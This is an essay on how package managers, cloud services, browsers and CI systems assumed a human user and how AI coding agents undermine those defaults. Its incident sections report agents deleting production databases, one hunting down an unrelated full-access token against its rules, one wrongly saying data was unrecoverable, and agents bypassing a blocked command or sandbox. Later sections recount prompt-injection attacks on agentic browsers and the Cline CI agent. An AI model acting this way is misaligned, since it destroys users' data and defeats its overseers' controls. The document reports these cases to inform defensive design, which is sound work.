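pnpm has made approval without a person easier over time. Its approval command offers a menu that needs an interactive terminal. Since version 10.32, pnpm has also been able to approve everything without prompts, and version 11 added a way to approve named packages without the menu, as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, notes. This is useful for scripts, and the menu was a weak obstacle anyway, since a harness can give its agent a terminal. Later versions of pnpm can also review agent skills, which are sets of instructions for AI agents, so its developers have at least considered agents as something to protect against.

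npm is stricter about publishing. From about January 2027, GitHub expects to stop certain access tokens from publishing a package directly. They will only be able to submit it, and the package will become public after a person approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. An agent that has only its user's token can't complete that step.

Asking for a second factor before every install script would be much more annoying than asking for one before publishing, because people install packages far more often than they publish them. JamieMagee rejected a suggestion to require a new review of every script after each update, arguing that "people click through, and the signal disappears". A check that recognises agents, like Prisma's, would spare human users the extra step.

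### Waiting for others to find the problem

A release delay works without a person present. Since version 11, released in April 2026, pnpm has by default avoided package versions less than 24 hours old. Its developers say registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. The delay is especially useful for agents if they tend to install the newest release, because it holds back new releases.

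However, pnpm doesn't strictly enforce its default 24-hour waiting period. According to its notes for version 11.1.3, if pnpm selects a version that is too new, presumably because no older one fits, it installs that version and adds it to a list of exceptions. The rule becomes strict when users set a waiting period themselves, even if they choose the same 24 hours. pnpm then asks for approval in an interactive terminal, or stops if there is no such terminal. A team that runs agents on a build server would be better protected by the strict rule.

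npm has offered a similar delay since February 2026, but leaves it off by default. One reason for caution is that a delay also holds back security fixes. pnpm partly avoids this by exempting the fixed version when its own audit command repairs a known flaw.

Sharma and colleagues consider delays part of the problem, because they keep projects on outdated versions longer. Their tool requires the latest release, which may be the version that pnpm is holding back. For most updates, pnpm's approach seems better, because waiting a day for a new feature rarely matters and a malicious release can steal a user's logins within seconds.

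VS Code's two-hour delay for extension updates is much shorter. InfoQ (2026) reports that it arrived with version 1.123 on 3 June 2026 and that users can still update by hand at any time. Extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, skip the wait, which InfoQ describes as strange. Two weeks later, version 1.125 let users choose how long to wait (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

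A two-hour delay may not be enough, since the malicious Axios versions were available for at least that long, although on a different registry. The delay also applies only to automatic updates, so it wouldn't help someone who installs a malicious extension for the first time.

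## Whose access does the agent use?

A coding agent normally uses its user's access. Once a programmer has logged in to a cloud provider or code host, the login usually stays on the machine, and any program the programmer starts can use it. This was reasonable while those programs did only what their users wanted. But since July 2025, agents have deleted the live databases of three organisations, and Amazon has had to explain an outage that involved its own agent. Providers have responded by making deletions reversible and keeping agents away from live data, but an agent can still use any login with broader access that it finds on the machine.

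### Why any program can use a stored login

A program that runs under a user's account can generally use the user's saved logins as well as the files. When a programmer logs in to a cloud provider or code-hosting site from the command line, the tool usually saves a token so that the programmer doesn't have to log in again for the next command. Many programmers also run a key agent (unrelated to AI agents), a background program that holds the keys for logging in to servers and uses them for any program in the same account. Some key agents can require the user's approval before each use, but they usually don't by default.

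A service that receives a valid token generally can't tell which program sent it, so the Shai-Hulud worm could publish packages with stolen logins. Sharing a login also goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 recommendation to give each program only the privileges its job requires. But sharing worked fairly well for honest programs. A backup script used its owner's cloud login only to make backups, because its code did nothing else.

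A coding agent can send any request the login permits, including requests nobody anticipated when the session began. It may also find logins its user has forgotten. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

### Checks that only people met

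Most programmers have permission to do far more damage than they ever do. They usually know which system is production, the live one that customers depend on, and which is a development or staging copy for testing. They often ask a colleague before changing production. Many cloud providers' websites also make customers type a database's name before deleting it, which gives them a chance to notice that it's the wrong one.

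Scripts can't answer such questions, so providers often left them out of the API, the interface programs use to send requests directly to a service. For example, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway's account of the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a storage volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same request through the API took effect immediately. Agents mostly work through APIs and command-line tools, so they didn't get the protection that people using the website got by default.

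The software has always relied on its users to know which system is production. Abdelwahab remarks that people understand the difference between production and staging even when the API treats them identically, and that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help. An agent has to work out the difference from names and settings, which may be wrong. Prisma mentions an agent that deleted 87 database tables after a request about a single field, because the project's settings pointed at the production database and the tool didn't check for this.

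### Replit's single database

Replit is a service where people build and run apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July 2025.

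He had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes were allowed, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's conversation. The agent still had access to the database and, according to SaaStr, ran destructive commands after some of its queries returned no data.

Development and production also shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The access the agent had for building the app therefore already covered the live data, and the agent didn't need to find a production login.

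The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a way to roll back database changes, and SaaStr did get its data back. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many reports repeated. That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model produces such explanations in the same way as its other text, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

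Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (SFist, 2025). Replit soon began giving apps separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to the development database by default. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the production database and sees its contents through a read-only copy. The app's owner can still edit live data by hand.

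The separation isn't complete, because publishing an app also applies the agent's structural changes in the development database to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The separation also took time to reach every app. Some copied apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's post.

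### Kiro at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter.

Amazon confirmed the disruption but disputed the explanation. It said the event affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It didn't mention the 13 hours or the decision to delete the environment in its published reply, so those details come only from the newspaper's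 unnamed sources. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. AWS told GeekWire that the second outage happened elsewhere in Amazon, and too little is public to say what access the tool had.

AWS told The Stack that the engineer in the December event was using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. That means someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation requests, but AWS didn't say which. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

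Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. If so, Amazon is right that the access settings were at fault, but they affected Kiro because it inherited its operator's permissions. An engineer with an overly broad role may never use most of its permissions, or even know about them.

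Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, although The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A reviewer who only approves the access won't see what the agent later does with it. The rule apparently doesn't cover all AI-assisted work, since Amazon told Fortune (2026) in March that its junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

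### How DataTalks.Club lost its servers

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, describes what followed in unusual detail.

Grigorev manages his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

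He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating them all again. Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, where it replaced the new state file, and Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed deleting everything through Terraform instead of item by item, he thought that sounded sensible and let it continue.

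By then, "everything" meant the course platform. At about 11 p.m., its database, servers and network were deleted, along with two and a half years of students' work. The production systems were at risk of deletion only after the old state file was added. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only produced duplicates.

Deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and learned that AWS still had a copy he couldn't see. AWS restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

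In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the agent was running with its permission prompts turned off. He doesn't blame Claude, because he saw the deletion and didn't stop it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment. The agent found a login that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume, but it didn't have the access to do so. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

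Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to his Railway account. The volume held production data. Deleting it took one request and nine seconds, and seemed to delete the backups too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

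The project's rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's account, but it fits the task, and Abdelwahab also writes that the agent treated deletion as a step toward fixing something unrelated.

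Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he listed limit where a token works, while Crane wanted one limited to a particular kind of action. Still, a token confined to staging would probably have protected the production data.

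### Making deletion reversible

Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and also delays deleting the backups. This is probably the best single change to come out of these incidents. The delay works no matter who sent the request, and nobody has to do anything when the request is made. With the delay in place, Railway could have cancelled the deletion even though Crane's agent had mistaken production for staging, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

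AWS could reverse Grigorev's deletion too, but only after he had paid for a better support plan and waited a day. Railway's customers can undo a deletion themselves. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, though the owner has to contact support to recover it.

A delay helps only if it covers the kind of deletion that occurred and someone notices in time. Replit's documentation distinguishes recovering a removed database from restoring rows deleted inside one. An agent with the database password can empty every table without touching the storage volume, so Railway's delay wouldn't apply.

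Independent backups cover more of these cases. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, and a nightly job restores the latest automatic backup into a working database to check that it's usable. He also turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletion until someone switches the protection off. An agent with enough access could switch it off, but it would have to do so explicitly.

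### Narrower tokens and separate identities

A narrow token limits what an agent can reach, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. But people have to predict what access a task will need. Many tokens are too broad, possibly because a token that is too narrow stops the work with an error, while excess access causes no visible problem until something goes wrong.

It also helps to give the agent its own identity, with separate permissions and a separate name in the provider's records. When an agent uses its user's token, those records normally show only the user. With a separate identity, an investigator can tell the two apart, and the user can cancel the agent's access without losing their own. Replit's rules come close to this by letting the owner, but not the agent, edit live data. In its reply, Amazon announced peer review but no separate identity for Kiro.

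Railway offers a partial version through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage. The agent then connects with short-lived tokens that aren't stored in a file. It also gets only a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab concludes that it therefore can't "go rogue".

The MCP server's narrower connection protects the user only if the agent can't reach anything broader. Crane's agent called the API directly with a token it had found, and an agent connected through the MCP server could do the same if an old token is still on the machine. Preventing this means removing old tokens or running the agent in a sandbox that hides them.

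Grigorev similarly thinks an agent should have no way to reach production. He recalls a post about a Codex agent that was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a short program to delete the files anyway. He hasn't cut his own agent off completely, because separate cloud accounts seemed like too much work for one person. But he did move the new website into its own Terraform project, and he told readers of alexeyondata that he now runs every Terraform command by hand.

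### Could a careless person have done the same?

A human with the same access could have caused the same damage. Amazon said this about Kiro, as did many people about PocketOS. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (roughly, "It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that online opinion had largely turned against Crane. A full-access token in a file and an API that deleted data immediately were dangerous before any agent used them. In Replit's case, a human developer could easily have mistaken one database for two.

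But a person or an ordinary script would have been less likely to make some of these mistakes. A script for managing web addresses would never have looked for another token. Someone who wanted to delete a staging volume would probably have used Railway's website, which requires confirmation and has a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion. Most developers would have left Lemkin's app alone after eleven warnings in capital letters.

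The DataTalks.Club case is a closer call. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then deleted everything, because he knows exactly what that does. He teaches Terraform, so this is believable, but he was judging himself afterwards and admits to overconfidence. He also decided against the agent's advice to keep the projects separate, and following it would probably have spared the course platform.

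Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, and four incidents that made the news can't show how often agents or people delete the wrong thing. But the repairs are useful whether or not agents make more mistakes. Deletions that people's scripts made through Railway's API couldn't be undone either, and the new delay protects those users too.

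## What does a browser assume about who is clicking?

Browser makers assumed that a person was clicking, and that this person could safely carry information from one website to another. They built strong barriers between websites, but these don't restrict the user, so they often don't restrict an AI agent acting in the user's place. In December 2025, Google published a design that limits which sites Chrome's own agent can act on. Two other Chrome defaults also became stricter, in response to malware and attacks on routers rather than agents. Coding tools now have their own browsers, and in October 2026 researchers reported that five of them had weakened protections that an ordinary browser provides.

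### What the browser leaves to its user

People open web pages all day without knowing who wrote them, and most pages contain code. VS Code relies on its user to vouch for a project folder's authors, but a browser can't do that for web pages, so it restricts every page.

The main restriction is the same-origin policy, where an origin is roughly one website. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in another. The policy stops the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page, even if the malicious site displays that page inside its own. Chrome also runs different sites in separate processes, a protection called Site Isolation.

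None of this applies to the user, who can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form on any other site without the browser interfering.

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The site then treats those requests as the user's own, and a click on a button counts as a decision to buy something, send a message or delete a file.

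These conventions were never perfect, since people click on things by mistake and attackers have long tricked them into it. But a person reading a bank's page doesn't normally follow instructions in the advertisement next to it. An agent might, because of prompt injection, and if it runs in the user's own browser, it also has the user's logins. The site can't easily tell whether the user or the agent clicked.

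Even small browser features can be designed for a person looking at the screen. A password field shows dots so that nobody nearby can read what the user types, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents in some browsers could read the hidden text.

### An agent between two websites

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI assistants. Some gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Others let the agent use the browser much as a person would, including reading material from one site and entering it on another. A malicious page that misled such an agent could get information that the browser would otherwise have kept from it.

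They conclude that in several products, the barrier between sites is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This is considerably weaker protection, because the browser applies the policy with ordinary code that follows the same rule every time, whereas a model that resists one misleading page may be misled by the next.

The researchers carried out a complete attack only on ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since retired. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the attack, but that doesn't show that a prompt injection would have worked on them. The attack also required the sensitive site to let other sites display its pages, which many sites block.

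Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack, and Anthropic hadn't replied by April. The researchers list Firefox both among those that declined and among those that hadn't replied.

Stronger evidence came in August at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, where Zenity Labs took over Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge with ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation, Notebookcheck reports. The victim didn't have to click anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had placed Edge among the more limited but safer products, so limiting an assistant's features evidently didn't make it immune. However, the two teams tested for different things, about six months apart.

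Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. This is difficult because people want agents for their ability to work across several sites.

### How Chrome limits its own agent

Google had published its answer a month earlier in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Parker concedes that a misled agent with unrestricted access could create "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". But an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a shop needs access to both, so Chrome's design draws a boundary around the task instead of around each site.

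For each task, a separate component selects the relevant sites and decides whether the agent may only read each one or may also click and type there. Content from all other sites stays hidden from the model, even when it is embedded in a page the agent is reading. The agent can propose a new site, but the component has to approve it. Because this component never receives untrusted web content, a malicious page can't directly influence its decisions.

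The simpler first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the conditions for an attack in Chrome a few weeks later, though they don't give this explanation.

Even the full design can't help much when the misleading text is on a site the task needs, such as in a customer review on a shop's site. To address this, Chrome has a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives only a description of the action, so it is harder to mislead but has less information to judge by.

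Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" for the user. Parker is right to say "try", because Chrome has to detect which clicks will have serious consequences, and web pages don't label their buttons that way.

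Berschadski (2026) sounds more certain in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post for business customers. He writes that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action", but gives no figures for how often Chrome recognises one. He also describes a useful change to Chrome's History, which now labels pages that the agent visited in the background. VS Code, by contrast, keeps agents' commands out of the shell history. Neither post mentions any signal telling the website that an agent is clicking, so the website presumably still receives what looks like its customer's click.

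Unlike many defaults in other tools, these measures were a direct response to agents. They apply to Google's own agent and don't necessarily cover one that controls Chrome from outside. The assistant can also introduce flaws, such as CVE-2026-0628 in Chrome's Gemini panel, which could expose the camera, the microphone and local files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the flaw, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

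### The remote debugging default

Chrome's remote debugging interface lets another program control the browser, mainly so that developers can test websites. It gives that program access to nearly everything the user has, including cookies. This was reasonable when remote debugging was on only if a developer had deliberately started Chrome with it.

But malware on the same machine can also start Chrome with remote debugging on. Harris (2025) explains in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that Google strengthened cookie encryption in 2024, which substantially reduced one kind of account theft. Thieves then turned increasingly to remote debugging, a method people had discussed since 2018.

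From version 136, Chrome therefore blocks remote debugging of the user's main profile, which holds their logins and browsing data. Harris announced this on 17 March 2025. Developers have to use a separate profile with a different encryption key, or an edition of Chrome made for automated testing, which keeps the old behaviour. The change applies to Windows, Linux and macOS, according to Google's release notes for businesses.

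Harris gives malware as the reason for the change and never mentions AI agents, but the change limits them too. An agent that starts Chrome for remote debugging now gets a profile without the user's logins, so it can do much less damage if it is misled. It also can't finish tasks that require the user to be signed in, which gives people who want those tasks done a reason to look for another way.

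Agent Zero is an AI agent that can control a user's browser. According to its documentation, users can enable remote debugging for a Chrome session that is already running. Chrome shows a prompt the first time the agent tries to take control, and accepting it gives the agent access to the session's cookies and site data. This is better than the old default because the user has to agree, but agreeing gives the agent access to every site where they are logged in, including many unrelated to the task.

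Agents can also reach the browser through extensions. aicentral reports in *open sesame* that on 8 May 2026 OpenAI released a Chrome extension that gives Codex access to the live state of the user's browser. Anthropic's Claude extension had passed seven million downloads. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Anthropic's extension, because an extension can do more inside a page than the agents built into some browsers.

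### Services on the user's own machine

Programmers often run small services on their own computers, such as a test copy of a website. Many of these services have no password because their developers expected only other programs on the same machine to call them. But the browser is one of those programs, and it sends requests on behalf of any page the user opens. The same-origin policy usually keeps the page from reading the reply, but the request can do harm even if the page can't read it.

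Google (2025) announced on 9 June that Chrome would ask the user before letting a website connect to the local network or to the user's own machine. Google wanted to stop websites from sending forged requests to routers and other devices and from identifying people by what is on their network, but it didn't mention agents.

Users could try the restriction in Chrome 138. The permission arrived in version 142, and version 145 added separate permissions for the local network and the user's own machine, according to chrisdavidmills (2026), who was updating public data on browser features. The separation seems sensible because a programmer might not realize that "local network" includes their own machine. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* quotes a prompt that mentions only connecting to "any device on your local network", which might bring to mind a printer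 and not the test database on the programmer's laptop.

Coding agents make this protection more valuable because they regularly start test sites and may use MCP servers on the same machine. A hostile page open in Chrome now needs permission to reach those sites and servers. But the prompt doesn't restrict the agent. If the agent calls a local service from the shell, the request never passes through Chrome, and the service accepts it because it comes from a local program.

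### VS Code gives its agents a browser

An agent that builds a web page needs to see the result. Wullems (2026) notes in *agents can now verify your ui changes* that agents could already write tests for a program's logic, but a person still had to check whether a button appeared. He had tried connecting an agent to separate browser-control tools. VS Code 1.110 (February 2026) let agents use the editor's built-in browser if the user enabled the feature.

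On 1 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the browser tools were generally available and on by default. An agent can now open pages, click, type, take screenshots and run longer scripted sequences. Workspace Trust and approval prompts still apply.

By default, a page the agent opens gets a fresh session without the user's cookies, and agents working in parallel can't see each other's tabs. The agent can't read a tab the user opened unless the user shares it. This fairly cautious default suits most programming work, since a test site on the programmer's own machine rarely needs a real login.

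Sharing a tab gives the agent much more access, because the agent then works in the tab's existing session, with its cookies and sign-in state, according to Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents*. The user can withdraw access at any time, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done on the site. If the agent tries to open a site that the user already has open, VS Code first suggests sharing the existing tab. A user who accepts to save time may give the agent a logged-in account when a fresh session would have been enough.

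In autopilot mode, where the agent works without checking in at each step, VS Code declines any request to share a tab. By contrast, npx installs the package when nobody is there to answer its prompt. Declining is the better default here because the agent can still open its own page, and the worst likely result is an unfinished test.

VS Code's browser also has separate permissions for each site. A page that wants the camera, microphone or location needs the user's approval, which an agent can't give on the user's behalf. In a folder the user hasn't trusted, the browser doesn't keep cookies or share them between tabs, according to Microsoft's *Integrated browser*.

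Cursor's agent can use a browser too. Cursor recommends that users approve each browser action, though they can allow some or all actions in advance. Business customers can list the sites that the agent may open automatically. If they leave the list empty, Cursor allows every site. VS Code's first list of approved terminal commands was also empty, but its agent had to ask before running any command, so someone who knows one product could easily misread an empty list in the other.

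### Flaws in five built-in browsers

VS Code's permissions control what a website may ask for and which tabs an agent may use. They are useful only if the browser also stops pages from reaching the rest of the machine. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. It called the pattern EMBRACE.

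*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The makers of the coding tools had loosened their browsers so that the AI could preview a project or read a tab, and in each product one of the rules failed.

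| Tool | Reported by Forever Security | Status on 30 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | After GitHub had fixed it | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
| Codex | 27 July | Unpatched; OpenAI said it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | 10 September | Unpatched; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Unclear; Anthropic declined this report but accepted a similar one |

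The dates come from Cornelißen (2026), *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (roughly, "Built-in browsers in AI tools are vulnerable"). He found no fix in the release notes for that week's versions of VS Code and Codex.

In Cursor, a web page could pass text to the agent, which then asked to run a command. The user had to press Enter once to approve the command, and what they saw on the page looked harmless. That keypress counted as consent, although the user hadn't understood what they were agreeing to.

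Cursor's sandbox blocked the command in the researchers' test, but the agent then tried again without the sandbox, though nothing on the page had told it to. A sandbox is much weaker if the agent can decide to run commands outside it, just as Copilot's permission prompts were when Copilot could turn them off. According to Cornelißen, the attack didn't work with every model. Cursor fixed the flaw without publishing an advisory or saying which version contained the fix, so users' only option is to install the latest version.

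Copilot's browser could show a false address. People check the address bar before typing a password, because a fake login page can look exactly like the real one. Copilot gave the agent the same false address, so checking it would have misled the agent too. GitHub found and fixed this flaw independently.

The other three reports concern the rule about local files. Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever Security's reports, saying that Workspace Trust or a similar trust prompt already covers the risk. Anthropic then accepted an equivalent report that Noma Security had filed one day after Forever Security's. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers have said whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI never answered Forever Security, but told the technology news site The Register that it knew about the problem.

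The companies' position has some logic. A user who trusts a project has already allowed its code to run, and a malicious project could do plenty of harm through its tests or build tasks. But someone who opens a page in a browser has good reason to expect the browser's usual restrictions, even if they trusted the folder earlier.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research and whose company sells monitoring for AI agents, told Zorz that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and that the prompt therefore gives "zero protection". That is an overstatement, since VS Code now lets people read a project before they trust it, and some presumably do. But he is right that people who need an agent are under pressure to accept the prompt.

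Until the remaining flaws are fixed, Cornelißen advises people not to open local web pages from unfamiliar projects in the browsers built into Codex or VS Code, and to look through such projects themselves before asking an agent to set them up. He also suggests logging in to websites in an ordinary browser. That is good advice for a person, but an agent testing a site with a login page will usually use whichever browser its tool provides.

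## What does a CI system assume about who started the job?

GitHub Actions lets strangers start many jobs. That was tolerable while a job followed a fixed script that the project's maintainers had written and reviewed. A coding agent inside a job chooses its commands after reading text that strangers can write. In February 2026, someone used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline. They probably got in through another agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. GitHub has since tightened several defaults, mostly without mentioning agents.

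### How a job starts and what it can reach

Each workflow lists the events that start it, called triggers. Only maintainers can cause some of these, such as adding code to the project's main version. But anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request, or comment on one. An outsider can also propose a change by making a copy of the project, called a fork, editing it, and sending the maintainers a pull request, which asks them to merge the edits into the original.

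Besides its token, a job may hold secrets, such as the passwords for publishing a release. A job that only runs tests usually needs neither secrets nor write access, so GitHub restricts these jobs when they test an outsider's code. When GitHub (2021) introduced settings for the token's permissions, it kept the token read-only for pull requests from public forks, whatever the project's settings. A maintainer also has to approve an outsider's first run, and later reviews the change and decides whether to merge it.

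Some jobs need more access, for example to test a change against a private package registry. GitHub offers a second trigger for these jobs, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own workflow with the project's token and secrets. It needs no manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026). The trigger is safe if the job runs only the project's own code, but maintainers have repeatedly written jobs that fetch and run an outsider's code, which gives that code the project's access.

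The cloud-engineering company Cloud Posse had long recommended that a maintainer approve workflows before they run on pull requests. That approval doesn't cover every trigger, though the company's *Security Update* acknowledges that people easily assume it does. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation were still warning that strangers can start jobs that may have access to secrets, according to Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026).

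### From fixed scripts to agents

The safety of a CI job depended on its script, because there was never a person at the keyboard who could stop a command that looked wrong. Maintainers wrote the script in advance, colleagues could review it, and it ran the same steps whoever started the job. For example, a job that labelled new issues would only label them, whatever text a stranger put in an issue.

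In practice, many scripts were less safe than that. A workflow can paste outside text, such as an issue's title, straight into a shell command, and the shell may run part of it. Nesbitt (2026), who counted security weaknesses in the workflows of Python packages, matched 27 of GitHub's 49 advisories about Actions to this kind of mistake. Maintainers can fix it by keeping the text separate from the command.

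They can't do the same for an agent, because it has to read the issue to do its work and the model has no firm boundary between text and instructions. In a post about a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub component, Microsoft (2026) contrasts Actions, which it describes as a system for deterministic automation such as running tests and deploying builds, with agents, where "natural language can be treated as instruction".

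A reviewer reading an agent's workflow can check the prompt, the list of permitted tools, and how much access the agent has, but not the commands it will run, because the model hasn't chosen them yet.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in an editor or a terminal, and its makers have celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a different agent, Claude Code, to the project's CI to save themselves work. Whenever anyone opened an issue, Claude Code ran and gave a first response.

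Later that month, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that a misleading issue could make the agent run a stranger's commands, as he describes in *Clinejection*. It worked every time he tested it in a copy of the project. The maintainers had restricted the job's token, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's AI service. But the job shared a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. The second job's publishing tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

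Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing tokens, and began replacing its credentials.

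Someone else may already have used the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job had failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised from his own research tool. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working Cline credentials. He passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens and its audit had found no unauthorised releases.

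Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30.

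The unauthorised version was therefore the current release for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected may be lower, since build servers download packages too. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, and the advisory rates the severity as low. That rating reflects what the attacker chose to install, but an install script could just as easily have stolen logins.

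In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) treats the release as the result of the flaw Khan reported. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there. His caution seems right, although the timing and the anonymous email make the agent a likely entry point.

Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had helped reduce its exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and anyone with the npm token could publish without it. Cline now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect, which lets the job prove its identity to the registry without a long-lived npm token that someone could steal.

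### Cline's choices and other people's defaults

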